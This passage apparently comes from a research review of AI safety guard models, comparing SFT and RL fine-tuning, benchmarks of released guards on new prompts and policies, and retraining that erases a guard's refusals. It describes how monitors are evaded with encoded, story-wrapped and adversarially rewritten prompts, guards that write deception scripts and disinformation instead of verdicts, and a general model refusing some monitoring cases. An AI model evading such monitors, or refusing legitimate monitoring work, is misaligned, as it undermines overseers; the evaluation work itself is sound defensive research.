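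The other rows show much smaller losses. SFT on L5 lowered scores by 6.8 points on L1 and 1.4 points on L2 and raised the average across policies, although Piao and colleagues describe training on L5 as causing severe drops on both. SFT on L4 also raised the average slightly, but it lowered the L5 score by 12 points. Outside the L1 row, SFT did no worse than RL on average.

The model also learned less from RL. After RL on L1, accuracy on L1 rose only from 47.5% to 50.0%, although the right answer never changed. Piao and colleagues used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to the same prompt and favours those that score above the group's average. The model learns nothing when all the answers agree, which may have happened often here. RL may have harmed performance on other policies less partly because it changed the model less.

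### SFT and RL on the same examples

The comparison between QwenGuard and SafeGuard-VL-RL is stronger evidence for RL, because both models learned from the same mixed data:

| | Base model | SFT (QwenGuard) | RL (SafeGuard-VL-RL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwenGuard's own benchmark | 57.08 | 84.57 | 71.78 |
| UnsafeBench | 41.71 | 43.56 | 62.39 |
| SafeEditBench | 48.68 | 32.76 | 45.59 |
| General average | 56.92 | 35.98 | 57.02 |

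UnsafeBench is a separate collection of harmful and harmless images. RL raised the UnsafeBench score by about 21 points without changing general skill. SFT produced a larger gain on the familiar benchmark but almost none on UnsafeBench.

QwenGuard's small gain on UnsafeBench is an average of large changes in both directions. Its F1 rose from 47.2 to 74.2 on shocking images and from 35.5 to 51.2 on sexual ones, but fell from 33.9 to 23.0 on deception, from 23.3 to 12.2 on political content and from 23.0 to 3.7 on spam. None of the nine categories in Helff and colleagues' policy corresponds to deception, politics or spam, so the guard may have learned to flag only the harms that policy lists. That can't fully explain the losses, because F1 also fell from 69.1 to 50.0 on violence, which the policy covers.

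The two guards differ in what they were trained to produce as well as in the training algorithm. SFT trained QwenGuard to reproduce whole reports, including the JSON and the rationale. Many rationales for policy exceptions ended with the same sentences, because Helff and colleagues appended a standard statement that the policy allows the content. RL rewarded SafeGuard-VL-RL for the right verdict and didn't prescribe the wording. An SFT run on the verdict alone would show how much of the damage came from imitating the reports. There are other reasons to expect RL to cause less forgetting, but this experiment can't isolate them.

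Piao and colleagues' full method adds an SFT stage before RL, which reduces some general skill. They collected about 100,000 images with harmful content and had the base model describe them. It tended to leave out the harmful details, so a second model, Gemma 27B, rewrote the descriptions to include them. They then trained the base model on the rewritten captions, without safe or unsafe labels.

| | UnsafeBench | General average |
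|---|---|---|
| Base model | 41.71 | 56.92 |
| SFT on captions without the rewriting step | 53.22 | 54.51 |
| SFT on rewritten captions | 66.96 | 53.37 |
| SFT on rewritten captions, then RL | 72.16 | 53.09 |

The full method therefore loses 3.8 points of general skill, almost all of it in the SFT stage. Piao and colleagues call general performance stable across these versions, which is generous, though the loss is less than a fifth of QwenGuard's. They intended the rewriting to protect general skill by keeping the captions close to the base model's own wording, but the version without it scored a point higher on the general tests. This may be partly because they instructed Gemma to delete descriptions unrelated to the harm, so the fine-tuned model was trained to ignore much of each picture.

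### Policies that reverse the right answer

An average over policies can reward a monitor for being generally strict or generally lenient. The Policy Shift Score that Song and colleagues devised avoids this by requiring both verdicts in a pair to be right. They tested both guards and the shared base model, then trained a guard of their own, PolicyShiftGuard-7B, from that base:

| | Accuracy | F1 | Policy Shift Score |
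|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 52.6 | 20.6 | 4.8 |
| QwenGuard-7B | 47.2 | 39.2 | 9.6 |
| SafeGuard-VL-RL | 53.4 | 51.0 | 4.0 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 78.1 | 76.9 | 72.1 |

RL's advantage over SFT disappears on these pairs. Both guards and the base model score well below the 25% expected from coin tosses, which means they usually repeat the same verdict when the policy changes. The base model could barely do this task before fine-tuning, so the test can't show whether fine-tuning destroyed the ability. It does show that SafeGuard-VL-RL doesn't follow policies reliably, despite its better average on SafeEditBench.

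PolicyShiftGuard shows that SFT can teach the missing skill. Song and colleagues first trained the model on 3,000 examples in which they shuffled the order and the labels of the policies, so that it couldn't rely on a rule always appearing in the same place. They then used 3,816 examples built around matched pairs, with the same image under a blocking policy and an allowing one. Besides the usual error on each answer, the second stage has a penalty for each pair:

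penalty = max(0, *m* − (*s*<sub>block</sub> − *s*<sub>allow</sub>))

Here *s*<sub>block</sub> is the model's score for "unsafe" under the blocking policy, *s*<sub>allow</sub> is its score under the allowing policy, and *m* is the gap the developer wants between them. A model that ignores the policy gives both prompts the same score, so it receives the full penalty *m*. SFT on L1 had the opposite incentive because it did not penalize ignoring the policy.

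When Song and colleagues removed this penalty but kept the second stage, average F1 fell from 76.9 to 59.2, below the 72.9 the model had reached after the first stage. Without the direct comparison, more examples of the same kind therefore made the model worse. The full second stage raised the Policy Shift Score from 57.5 to 70.4 on policies held out of training but lowered it from 83.1 to 73.8 on the familiar policy families.

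The trained answers are very short, usually no more than five tokens. A version that wrote out its reasoning, trained with SFT and then RL, reached an average F1 of only 64.6. So whether SFT or RL works better depends on the examples and the form of the answer. PolicyShiftGuard-7B also scored 61.7 on SafeEditBench, compared with 48.7 for its base. Neither QwenGuard nor SafeGuard-VL-RL beat that base. But Song and colleagues' main results don't include a general exam, so the guard could have become better at following policies while losing other skills.

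### A small encoder

GLiNER Guard is a cleaner test of lost ability because it can't fail by writing in the wrong format. The encoder takes a text and a list of possible labels, then scores how well each label fits. Its base model, GLiNER2, could already do this for many kinds of label. Minko and colleagues fine-tuned a multilingual version of GLiNER2 with 209 million weights on 467,273 examples, most of them about safety or personal data, and called the result Omni.

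| | GLiNER2 | Omni |
|---|---|---|
| Safety, average F1 | 66.6 | 76.9 |
| Sentiment of film reviews, accuracy | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| Intent of bank customers, accuracy | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| Names of people, places and other entities, F1 | 59.0 | 51.4 |

More than half of the safety gain came from one of the five tests, which covers chatbot responses in many languages. The score on that test rose from 29.9 to 58.9. On responses in the Aegis 2.0 collection, the score fell slightly, from 75.7 to 74.6.

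The sentiment loss is larger than the difference in raw scores makes it look, because guessing between two possible answers already scores 0.50. GLiNER2 scored 0.36 above chance and Omni scored 0.24 above it, a third less. The intent test has 77 possible answers, so guessing scores only about 0.01, and Omni kept roughly five sixths of GLiNER2's score above chance. Entity scores fell by between 5 and 12 points across all five subject areas.

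Omni's training data included labels for tone and intent, which makes its losses on sentiment and intent more surprising. The training may have taught the encoder to read such labels in the narrow sense they have in moderation. Or it may have overwritten features that GLiNER2 used for film reviews and banking questions. Minko and colleagues didn't try briefly retraining Omni on other tasks, so their results don't show which explanation is right.

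The encoder kept the skills that appeared in its training data, as expected from catastrophic forgetting. That data included about 109,000 examples of finding personal details such as names and identity numbers. On a Russian test of this task, without extra rules to clean up the output, Omni averaged 72.8 across the types of detail, compared with 68.8 for the multilingual GLiNER2.

The size of the losses is somewhat uncertain. Minko and colleagues cite the original GLiNER2 paper for the earlier sentiment, intent and entity scores and don't specify the multilingual version they fine-tuned. If the original was better at English than the multilingual version, part of the drop predates safety training.

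The two compact versions of GLiNER Guard did much worse on bank customers' intent, at 0.08 and 0.01, because they had never learned GLiNER2's skill of matching texts to arbitrary labels, not because they had forgotten it. Minko and colleagues trained them for safety from scratch, starting from a general language encoder that lacked this skill. Their safety scores, 73.8 and 74.3, are close to Omni's, so a buyer who looked only at safety tests would hardly notice the difference.

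### Why the text monitors lost so little

Several differences in design could explain why Martin and Roger's monitors kept their general scores when QwenGuard and Omni didn't:

| Training run | Weights | Examples | What the model learned to produce | Change in general skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Martin and Roger, cyber harm | 8 billion | 42,000 | One digit | About 0 |
| QwenGuard-7B | 7 billion | 4,571 | A JSON report | −20.9 |
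| SafeGuard-VL, captions only | 7 billion | About 100,000 | A description | −3.6 |
| SafeGuard-VL-RL | 7 billion | 4,571 | Its own answer, with a reward | +0.1 |
| GLiNER Guard Omni | 0.2 billion | 467,273 | Scores for labels and passages | −7.6 to −12 |

Model size can't explain QwenGuard's loss, since the text monitor that had no loss was only slightly larger. Small size may have contributed to Omni's loss, because a network with 209 million weights has little spare capacity.

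The length of the trained outputs is a more plausible cause. The rationales that Helff and colleagues print are 60 to 100 words long. If a full report takes about 120 tokens, QwenGuard trained on roughly 550,000 answer tokens in each pass through its data, 13 times as many as Martin and Roger's monitor, despite having a ninth as many examples. From those tokens it learned how to begin, structure and end a reply. But length alone doesn't explain the loss, because SafeGuard-VL's captions must have added up to millions of tokens, and training on them lowered its score by only 3.6 points. Repetition may do more damage than length, since QwenGuard's targets all had the same structure, whereas captions vary with the picture.

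The variety of the training prompts doesn't explain well which models lost general skills. QwenGuard was trained on variations of one policy, with no ordinary questions about images. Martin and Roger's cyber training was just as narrow, yet it didn't lower the exam scores. Omni had the most varied training, with up to six tasks per example, and still lost skill on tasks outside the mix. Narrow prompts might do harm mainly when the model also learns a long, fixed way of answering, but none of these studies varied the two separately.

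LoRA, which Martin and Roger used throughout, is the hardest explanation to rule out. Helff and colleagues don't name their training method, but their learning rate of 0.00002 and three passes through the data are typical of training all the weights. LoRA doesn't always prevent losses, since Edman and colleagues' hate speech model got worse in Arabic and Hindi after training with a version of it. Its effect also can't be separated from the choice of test, because QwenGuard was tested on visual perception and the text monitors on written exams. How QwenGuard would do on text alone is unknown.

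An experiment to separate these causes would take fairly little compute, since each of Helff and colleagues' training runs took less than four hours on five GPUs. A developer could fine-tune Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the same 4,571 examples in four ways, training with LoRA or updating all the weights, with either full reports or one-word verdicts as the target output. Scoring BLINK from the probabilities of the answer letters would then show how much of any remaining loss was in perception and how much in the format.

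## Released guard models tested on unfamiliar inputs and policies

Few developers publish before-and-after tests like those of QwenGuard and Omni, so most of what researchers know about released guards comes from comparing finished products with each other and with general models. This evidence is observational, because the products differ in size, age, training data and purpose as well as in fine-tuning. In the few tests that include both a guard and its base model, the guards separated harmful from harmless text about as well as their base models or better, but were worse at following some other instructions.

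### General models against specialised products

*The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) makes the best-known case against specialised monitors. It compared six general models with five commercial monitors on BELLS, a benchmark from the French safety centre CeSIA. The title borrows a phrase from the computer scientist Rich Sutton, who argued that general methods with more computing power tend to beat hand-crafted ones.

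The benchmark has 990 direct prompts: 330 harmless, 330 borderline and 330 harmful, with 30 harmful prompts for each of 11 kinds of harm. The researchers also made more than 5,000 disguised versions. Some use an encoding such as base64, which turns text into a string of letters and digits. Others wrap the request in a story, or come from an attacking model that rewrites a request until it gets through. The general models had only a short instruction to output 1 for a harmful prompt and 0 for a benign one. The score is

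score = ¼*D*<sub>direct</sub> + ¼*D*<sub>disguised</sub> + ½(1 − *F*)

where the two *D* terms are the shares of harmful prompts caught and *F* is the share of harmless direct prompts flagged. The paper's ranking appears to have swapped its two detection columns, since it gives LLM Guard 79.9% on direct prompts although that product caught none in nine of the 11 kinds of harm. With the columns put right, some of the results (in percent, except the score) are:

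| Monitor | Direct harm caught | Disguised harm caught | Harmless flagged | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 86.6 | 86.8 | 1.5 | 0.926 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78.6 | 89.6 | 6.2 | 0.890 |
| Mistral Large | 87.0 | 64.4 | 10.6 | 0.825 |
| NeMo (Nvidia) | 86.2 | 79.5 | 18.9 | 0.820 |
| Lakera Guard | 66.5 | 77.8 | 10.1 | 0.810 |
| LLM Guard | 0.2 | 79.9 | 0.0 | 0.700 |
| Prompt Guard (Meta) | 4.9 | 54.5 | 0.6 | 0.646 |

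All six general models scored higher than all five products, but some of the gaps are small. Mistral Large's lead over Lakera Guard is 0.015, and each score has a margin of error of more than 0.03. GPT-4 may also have had a slight advantage because it did the first round of labelling, although human reviewers checked the harmful and borderline prompts. The scoring method makes poor monitors look better than they are, because a monitor that flags nothing or everything still gets 0.5. This is how LLM Guard reached 0.700 while missing almost every direct request.

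These results are a good reason not to buy LLM Guard as a general filter, but they are weak evidence about the effects of fine-tuning. The general models were far larger. DeepSeek V3, another of the six, has 671 billion weights, while Prompt Guard has well under one billion. LLM Guard and Prompt Guard were also built for a narrower task, spotting jailbreaks, and as expected they caught far more disguised requests than direct ones. They probably never learned to judge direct requests, so they had no such ability to lose. NeMo, the best of the products, was GPT-3.5 in this test, with a detailed prompt from Nvidia instead of fine-tuning.

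Llama Guard 4 is a fairer comparison because Meta built it to judge harmful content in general. Mariaccia and colleagues tested it only on direct prompts, where it caught an average of 63% across the 11 kinds of harm, compared with 85% for GPT-4. But it caught 46.7% of requests for risky expert advice, more than any of the general models. GPT-4 caught 30.0% and DeepSeek V3 only 3.3%. Llama Guard's policy lists specialised advice as a kind of harm, whereas a model that is asked only whether a prompt is harmful has to use its own definition. These figures are rough because there were only 30 prompts for each kind of harm.

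The natural comparison for Llama Guard is an ordinary Llama model. Mariaccia and colleagues tried several, but the models failed to answer the yes/no question more than half the time, so the results were unusable. The benchmark shows that capable general models make good monitors, but it lacks the comparison that might have shown the effect of Meta's fine-tuning.

Specialised guards have done better in other tests. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) generated over 100,000 harmful and harmless examples from the rules in more than 150 policy documents, ranging from company codes of conduct to the EU AI Act. It tested 19 monitors, including GPT-4o with a monitoring prompt. Granite Guardian 3B, a guard from IBM with three billion weights, had a higher F1 than the GPT-4o monitor in nine of the 12 areas. In education it scored 80.0 against 62.9, and in law 80.2 against 71.0. The GPT-4o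 monitor scored higher in the three social media areas.

The same results show how uneven guards can be. ShieldGemma-2B scored 0 in finance and law, and Llama Guard 4 scored 6.0 on rules from the EU's data protection law, down from 64.4 for Llama Guard 2. A newer version of a guard can therefore lose coverage that the older one had. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (Mo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) attributes such unevenness to interference between kinds of threat and proposes routing each input to a specialized guard.

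Kang and colleagues then added adversarial text to harmful examples that five of the better monitors had all caught. WildGuard missed 19.8% of the altered examples, the GPT-4o monitor missed 64.5%, and a larger Granite Guardian missed 92.8%. So a general model isn't always the safer choice on unfamiliar inputs. It may understand an unusual request better and still be easier to fool with adversarial text. A guard that does well on new policies may also have little protection against such text.

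By 2026, the best small guards had largely caught up with general-purpose models at detecting ordinary harmful content. In *BELLS-O* (2026), monitors judged chatbot replies in 11 categories of harm. Averaged over the categories, Qwen3Guard-8B caught 94.9% of the harmful replies when its "controversial" verdict counted as a flag, compared with 93.5% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and 89.5% for GPT-5.2. These results show that a specialised guard can catch most direct harm, but detection rates alone can't distinguish better understanding from greater strictness. A larger guard also doesn't necessarily catch more. In *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, which tested 14 guards on 79,331 samples, a Qwen guard with four billion weights had the highest detection rate (84.0%).

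### Ten guards and 145 new prompts

Young measured the steepest reported drop on unfamiliar inputs, with Qwen3Guard-8B falling from 91.0% accuracy on public prompts to 33.8% on new ones. A small part of that drop comes from the higher share of harmful prompts in the new set, which has 135 harmful and 10 harmless prompts, compared with 800 and 500 in the public set. Young's tables make it possible to estimate detection of harmful prompts separately.

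Let *A* be a guard's accuracy on a set and *B* the share of harmless prompts that it passes. Young reports *B* only for both sets together, so the calculation has to assume that it was the same on each:

harmful prompts caught, public = (1,300 *A*<sub>public</sub> − 500 *B*) / 800

harmful prompts caught, new = (145 *A*<sub>new</sub> − 10 *B*) / 135

For Qwen3Guard, *B* is 91.2%. The first formula gives (1,183 − 456) / 800 = 91%, and the second gives (49.0 − 9.1) / 135 = 30%. The assumption hardly matters because the new set has only ten harmless prompts. Even if Qwen3Guard had misclassified all ten, it would have caught only 36% of the harmful prompts.

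Young gives both accuracies for nine of the ten guards (all figures are percentages):

| Guard | Accuracy, public → new | Harmful caught, public → new | Harmless passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0 → 33.8 | 91 → 30 | 91.2 |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1 → 41.5 | 84 → 38 | 91.8 |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8 → 46.9 | 83 → 44 | 88.0 |
| Nemotron Safety 8B | 64.8 → 24.1 | 49 → 19 | 89.8 |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 66.2 → 27.6 | 49 → 23 | 94.3 |
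| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5 → 29.7 | 34 → 25 | 95.9 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 60.9 → 51.0 | 59 → 50 | 64.1 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1 → 24.8 | 22 → 19 | 97.3 |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2 → 49.7 | 50 → 49 | 65.7 |

The main result holds, because Qwen3Guard did catch far fewer of the new prompts. The detection rates of WildGuard and Granite Guardian 3.3 also fell by about half. But Llama Guard 3 8B's detection rate barely changed, so almost all of its 26-point drop in accuracy came from the change in the mix of prompts.

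Young recommends judging guards mainly by how well they generalise, and suggests that Granite Guardian 3.2 5B may suit deployments that expect new attacks because it has the smallest gap. But its accuracy was close to 50% on both sets, so it had little room to fall. It caught more of the new harmful prompts than Qwen3Guard, but got a third of the harmless ones wrong. Granite Guardian 3.3 caught almost as many of the new harmful prompts and passed 88% of the harmless ones, so it looks like the better product despite a gap nearly six times as large.

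The cause of the real drops is less clear. Young suggests that the public prompts may have leaked into the guards' training data but notes that the study can't prove it. The new prompts also differ from the public ones because Young wrote them to get past guards, and there are no base-model results for comparison.

Some of the labels are also open to dispute. Across all the guards, 96.8% of the verdicts on the business prompts were wrong according to Young's labels. When nearly all the guards from several developers contradict a label, they may share a weakness, or the label may be stricter than their policies. At least one printed example is a question about defending against an attack, which many services would want to answer. Young's annotators agreed closely with each other, but that shows only that they shared a definition of harm. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* found that public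 benchmarks and guards apply inconsistent policies, which is why Qwen3Guard has a "controversial" verdict. That verdict would suit many of Young's new prompts. The description of Young's scoring program mentions only "Safe" and "Unsafe" for answers in this format, so it's unclear how the program counted "controversial" verdicts.

### Guards that answer instead of judging

Two of the guards sometimes wrote a substantive reply to the prompt, as a chatbot would, instead of classifying it. Nemotron Safety 8B did this in 13.6% of its responses and Granite Guardian 3.2 5B in 11.1%. Some of these replies contained the harmful material the prompt had asked for, including scripts for deceiving people and finished disinformation articles. The rates are approximate because Young found the replies with an automatic search for long conversational responses and checked only a sample by hand.

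These two text guards sometimes behaved as though they had no safety training. This is roughly the opposite of the problem with QwenGuard, which wrote a safety report about an ordinary street photograph. Young argues that the fine-tuning was too weak to override the base model's tendency to help, so certain prompts brought that tendency back. The failure is evidence that general abilities survived fine-tuning, though in a form that is undesirable in a monitor.

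It also helps to explain Granite Guardian's poor accuracy. The guard flagged 49.9% of harmful prompts and, according to Young's error analysis, passed only 12.5%. The scoring program apparently couldn't read its answers to the other 38% as either verdict. About four in five of the readable answers to harmful prompts were right, so much of the guard's weakness may come from failing to give a readable verdict rather than failing to recognise harm.

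Young warns that such a guard could produce harmful content. In most systems the user never sees the guard's output, so the more likely danger is that the software finds no verdict and lets the prompt through. An operator can prevent this by flagging any prompt that gets an unreadable answer, or by reading the probabilities of the two verdicts instead of having the guard write an answer. Flagging unreadable answers would cause more false alarms, because some of them are responses to harmless prompts.

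### Policies supplied in the prompt

Applying new policies takes a different ability from recognizing new kinds of attack, and *SafePyramid* is the most demanding test of how well monitors apply new policies. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) wrote three policies for each of its 1,000 conversations with the help of several language models. The monitor has to list every rule that the conversation breaks, usually about six.

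- **Level 0** policies have about 16 rules, and the monitor can judge each rule separately.
- **Level 1** policies have about 29 rules, because the researchers added exceptions that cancel other rules and conditions that tighten them.
- **Level 2** policies have about 33 rules in invented terminology, which the policy defines, so the monitor can't rely on what it already knows about harm.

The main score gives partial credit by comparing the monitor's list of broken rules with the correct list at four levels of strictness and averaging the results. If a conversation breaks six rules and the monitor misses one and wrongly adds another, the monitor passes at the two looser levels and gets half credit.

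| | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Whole policy at once** | | | | |
| GPT-5.5 | 70.7 | 56.8 | 32.9 | 54.2 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 56.8 | 12.1 | 2.1 | 23.6 |
| **One rule at a time** | | | | |
| GPT-5.5 | 64.5 | 69.9 | 32.1 | 55.5 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 65.3 | 64.7 | 27.2 | 52.4 |
| DynaGuard-8B | 17.1 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 6.5 |

GPT-5.5 had the best average of the ten general models, but only 34.9% of its lists were exactly right. It also refused to process 7.9% of the cases, and Zhang and colleagues leave these cases out of its score. A refusal is a failure for a monitor, and counting it as one would lower GPT-5.5's average to about 50, level with Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2.6.

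The large gap between GPT-5.5 and OpenAI's guard nearly disappears when the models judge one rule at a time, with the relevant exceptions and conditions already attached. So the guard can apply a single unfamiliar rule almost as well as GPT-5.5, but it has trouble keeping track of a long policy whose rules affect each other.

The difference in skill is smaller than the scores suggest, because a single mistake makes the whole list count as wrong. On level 1, the guard's lists were exactly right in 2.0% of cases when it was given the whole policy and 42.3% when it was given one rule at a time. If its errors on the roughly 29 rules were independent, it would need to judge about 87% of rules correctly to get the first result and 97% to get the second. Checking one rule at a time means running the guard about 29 times per conversation, which gives up much of the saving that made a small guard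 attractive.

SafePyramid has no result for plain gpt-oss-120b, so it can't show whether fine-tuning weakened the guard's understanding of long policies. On level 0, Zhang and colleagues found that models often matched a keyword in the conversation without checking who had said it or whether the speaker had denied it. General models such as GPT-5.5 also made this kind of error, so a monitor can rely on surface cues without any safety fine-tuning.

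DynaGuard's very low score is more surprising, because its developers designed it to follow custom policies. A test in *LPG* may help explain it. Shuffling the rules in a policy, which shouldn't affect any verdict, lowered DynaGuard-8B's accuracy from 81.7% to 74.2%. The accuracy of Qwen3-4B, a general model half its size, fell only from 75.6% to 72.8%, and rose from 77.3% to 77.7% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard was the most accurate on the original order but depended on it the most. Reasoning also helped Qwen3-4B in the test that deletes the rule a text breaks, raising the share of changed verdicts from 64% to 82%.

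A small guard can do much better when the policies are closer to its training. Kazemi Rad and colleagues tested AdaGuard, which has four billion weights, on policies they wrote themselves. It scored 88.2 when it could choose whether to reason, compared with 88.8 for the untuned Gemma 4 26B, and beat every other guard they tried. They developed both the guard and the test, so the new policies may resemble the training policies more than someone else's would.

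### A comparison made with Nvidia

*Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* ranks guard models, including several of Nvidia's Nemotron guards. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, made the comparison in partnership with Nvidia. It states that it carried out the analysis independently, and it publishes every prompt, but Nvidia's involvement is still a reason to look closely at the choices behind the ranking.

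Artificial Analysis ran each monitor on 7,232 prompts from three public collections and averaged the three F1 scores. One collection, XSTest, directly tests whether a monitor relies on alarming words. It contains 250 safe prompts with words that often appear in unsafe requests, and 200 unsafe prompts. All three collections date from 2023 or 2024, so developers have had years to train on them or on similar text. A high average is therefore mainly evidence of how well a monitor handles familiar inputs.

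The prompts also affect the ranking. Qwen3Guard and most of the Nemotron guards ran with their developers' own templates. ShieldGemma-9B got a guideline that covers more than the four kinds of harm its developer advertises, which made the task harder. gpt-oss-safeguard got a full policy with definitions and six worked examples, while its base model, gpt-oss, got a short instruction to decide whether a safety filter should block the text. A gap between the two could come from the prompts, and Artificial Analysis calls the gpt-oss results exploratory.

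### Guards and their base models

The two families with usable pairs are gpt-oss, which OpenAI fine-tuned into gpt-oss-safeguard, and Qwen3, which Alibaba's Qwen team fine-tuned into Qwen3Guard. The table shows scores out of 100 for the smaller gpt-oss pair and the 8-billion-weight Qwen pair.

| Test | Base model | Guard | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| **gpt-oss-20b and its guard** | | | |
| Several policies at once, all verdicts right | 32.1 | 43.6 | +11.5 |
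| OpenAI's 2022 moderation set, F1 | 78.7 | 82.9 | +4.2 |
| ToxicChat, F1 | 75.9 | 79.9 | +4.0 |
| Exam in 14 languages | 75.7 | 76.8 | +1.1 |
| Questions about people in short passages, clear answer | 89 | 93 | +4 |
| Obeying a developer's ban on a phrase | 66.1 | 43.9 | −22.2 |
| **Qwen3-8B and Qwen3Guard-8B** | | | |
| Safe or unsafe, average of four sets | 92.7 | 90.7 | −2.0 |
| Naming the broken rule, same sets | 76.5 | 47.4 | −29.1 |

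Fine-tuning gpt-oss into a guard improved its judgments of harm. The gain was largest on OpenAI's internal test, whose policies may resemble the ones in the guard's training. It was about a third as large on ToxicChat, where OpenAI used a short handwritten prompt. The guard also answered more questions about short passages correctly than gpt-oss did, whereas a general loss of understanding would lead to fewer correct answers.

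The losses are in obeying one instruction when another conflicts with it. OpenAI ran six such tests on each size of guard, and ten of the 12 scores were lower than the base model's, even though OpenAI had included training on which messages should take priority. The other two scores rose, including one for keeping the system prompt secret, which went from 83.2% to 99.3%. A guard reads text written by people who want to mislead it, so weaker resistance to conflicting instructions could matter in use. But these were chat tests, and the guard's resistance may differ when it classifies text.

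Outside tests of the gpt-oss pair found that the guard judges harm better than its base model, but they suggest that a better prompt can provide much of the same gain without extra training. In *BELLS-O*, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b caught more harm than gpt-oss-20b in every category with a figure for both. In *CourtGuard*, the guard judged 91.9% of 850 items correctly. The base model scored 73.4% as an ordinary judge and 78.8% when asked to reason. A version of the base model labelled "ML Commons", apparently using that industry group's list of hazards, scored 89.8%, and its difference from the guard could be chance.

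*GSPR* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports the Qwen3 results. When the models only had to choose between safe and unsafe, the guard's average was slightly lower than the base model's because of one of the four test sets, OpenAI's moderation data. The guard scored 73.4% on that set and the base model 85.3%, while on the other three the guard matched or slightly beat the base model. About 31% of the items in OpenAI's set are harmful, and given that proportion, the guard's accuracy and F1 imply that most of its errors were false alarms. Qwen3Guard may simply use a stricter definition of harm, especially if the researchers counted its "controversial" label as unsafe.

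Naming the broken rule is a better test of whether a guard can use a new policy, and here the loss is large. On one set, where every prompt is harmful, Qwen3Guard flagged 98.6% of the prompts but named the right category for none of them. Random choices from the list would sometimes have been right, so the guard must have used the category names from its training and ignored those in the prompt. Li and colleagues saw the same rigidity in Llama Guard 3 and GuardReasoner, which could write only in their fixed formats. This is consistent with a guard that no longer follows new instructions but may still understand the text well. The comparison also favours the base model somewhat, since Qwen3-8B averaged 371 words per answer in the study's other tests, while Qwen3Guard is built to give a short verdict.

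Li and colleagues also used RL to train two guards from Qwen3-8B on the same data, which removes the differences in size and starting point. One guard, following an earlier recipe called RSafe, always had the same policies in its prompt, while the other had policies that changed from example to example. Both were rewarded only for the right safe/unsafe verdict. On the four unfamiliar sets, they scored similarly on safe/unsafe verdicts, at 91.8% and 93.0%. But the guard with fixed policies named the right category in only 18.5% of cases, compared with 72.2% for the one with varied policies and 76.5% for the base model. Part of the gap may come from the test prompt, if the RSafe guard kept its fixed list there and never saw the new categories. Otherwise, the loss came from training on one unchanging set of rules, and it barely showed in the safe/unsafe scores.

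## Retraining an existing guard on new data

A company may want to adapt a finished guard to its own field, such as medicine or law, by retraining it on new examples. The retrained guard should then be compared with the guard before retraining, not with its base model. Results so far range from complete failure to almost no change. In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) report that IBM's Granite Guardian went from refusing 85% of harmful prompts to refusing none after training on 2,000 harmless examples.

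### Three guards trained on chat

Hossain and colleagues retrained the two-billion-weight Granite Guardian 3.0, Llama Guard 3 8B and WildGuard on examples from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions with answers. They used LoRA at rank 8 on compressed copies of the guards and went through the data three times, or about 188 updates.

They then gave each guard 20 harmful prompts and searched the outputs for words typical of a refusal. Outputs that contained neither a refusal nor harmful content counted as ambiguous. Before retraining, Granite Guardian refused 17 of the 20 prompts. Afterwards, all 20 outputs were ambiguous.

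Their explanation, the specialization hypothesis, is that a guard stores the difference between harmful and harmless text in a few directions among its activations. This makes the guard efficient, but training that disturbs those directions can ruin it.

### Measuring the change inside a guard

To look for such damage, the researchers compared each guard's activations on 40 harmful and 40 harmless prompts. For each layer they studied, they calculated a "safety subspace", a set of 32 directions, from the original guard:

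1. Record the activations at the last token of every prompt.
2. Subtract the harmful average from the harmful activations and the harmless average from the harmless ones.
3. Add 32 copies of the difference between the two averages, each multiplied by 5.
4. Use singular value decomposition, a standard method for finding the directions along which data vary most, and keep the top 32.

The added copies move the direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts to the top of the list. The other directions in the safety subspace mostly reflect differences between prompts of the same class, such as topic, so the subspace covers much more than safety. The 80 prompts include only 58 distinct ones, which can vary along at most 57 directions.

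Safety drift is the average distance that activations move within this subspace during retraining. The Fisher discriminant score measures how well the two classes stay apart:

score = ‖*μ*<sub>harmful</sub> − *μ*<sub>harmless</sub>‖ / (*σ*<sub>harmful</sub> + *σ*<sub>harmless</sub>)

Each *μ* is the average activation of a class, and each *σ* is the average distance of its members from that average. In the original Granite Guardian, the averages were 12.19 apart and the score was 0.68, so the two *σ* values added up to about 18. The score falls if the averages move closer together or the classes spread out.

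CKA compares how two models organise the same prompts. For each model, a researcher subtracts the average activation and makes a table *K* of the dot products between every pair of prompts, so that *K*<sub>ij</sub> is large when prompts *i* and *j* have similar activations. With *K*⁰ as the original guard's table,

CKA = Σ *K*<sub>ij</sub>*K*⁰<sub>ij</sub> / √(Σ *K*<sub>ij</sub>² × Σ (*K*⁰<sub>ij</sub>)²)

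Suppose each activation is a single number, and the original guard has an activation of 1 for two harmful prompts and −1 for two harmless ones. If retraining changes these values to −3 and 3, respectively, every activation has moved but CKA is still 1, because the same prompts are grouped together. If retraining instead puts one harmful and one harmless prompt at 1 and the other two at −1, CKA is 0.

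### The proposed penalty

Hossain and colleagues propose a remedy called Fisher-Weighted Safety Subspace Regularization (FW-SSR). It resembles elastic weight consolidation, but it penalises changes in activations instead of changes in weights. Each training step works as follows:

1. Run the original guard and the guard in training on some of the 80 prompts, and subtract one set of activations from the other.
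2. Measure this difference along each of the 32 directions in every layer studied, giving distances *d*<sub>j</sub>.
3. Multiply each distance by an importance weight *w*<sub>j</sub>, square the results and add them up.
4. Multiply the sum by a strength *λ* and add it to the ordinary training error:

total = error on Alpaca + *λ* Σ<sub>j</sub> (*w*<sub>j</sub>*d*<sub>j</sub>)²

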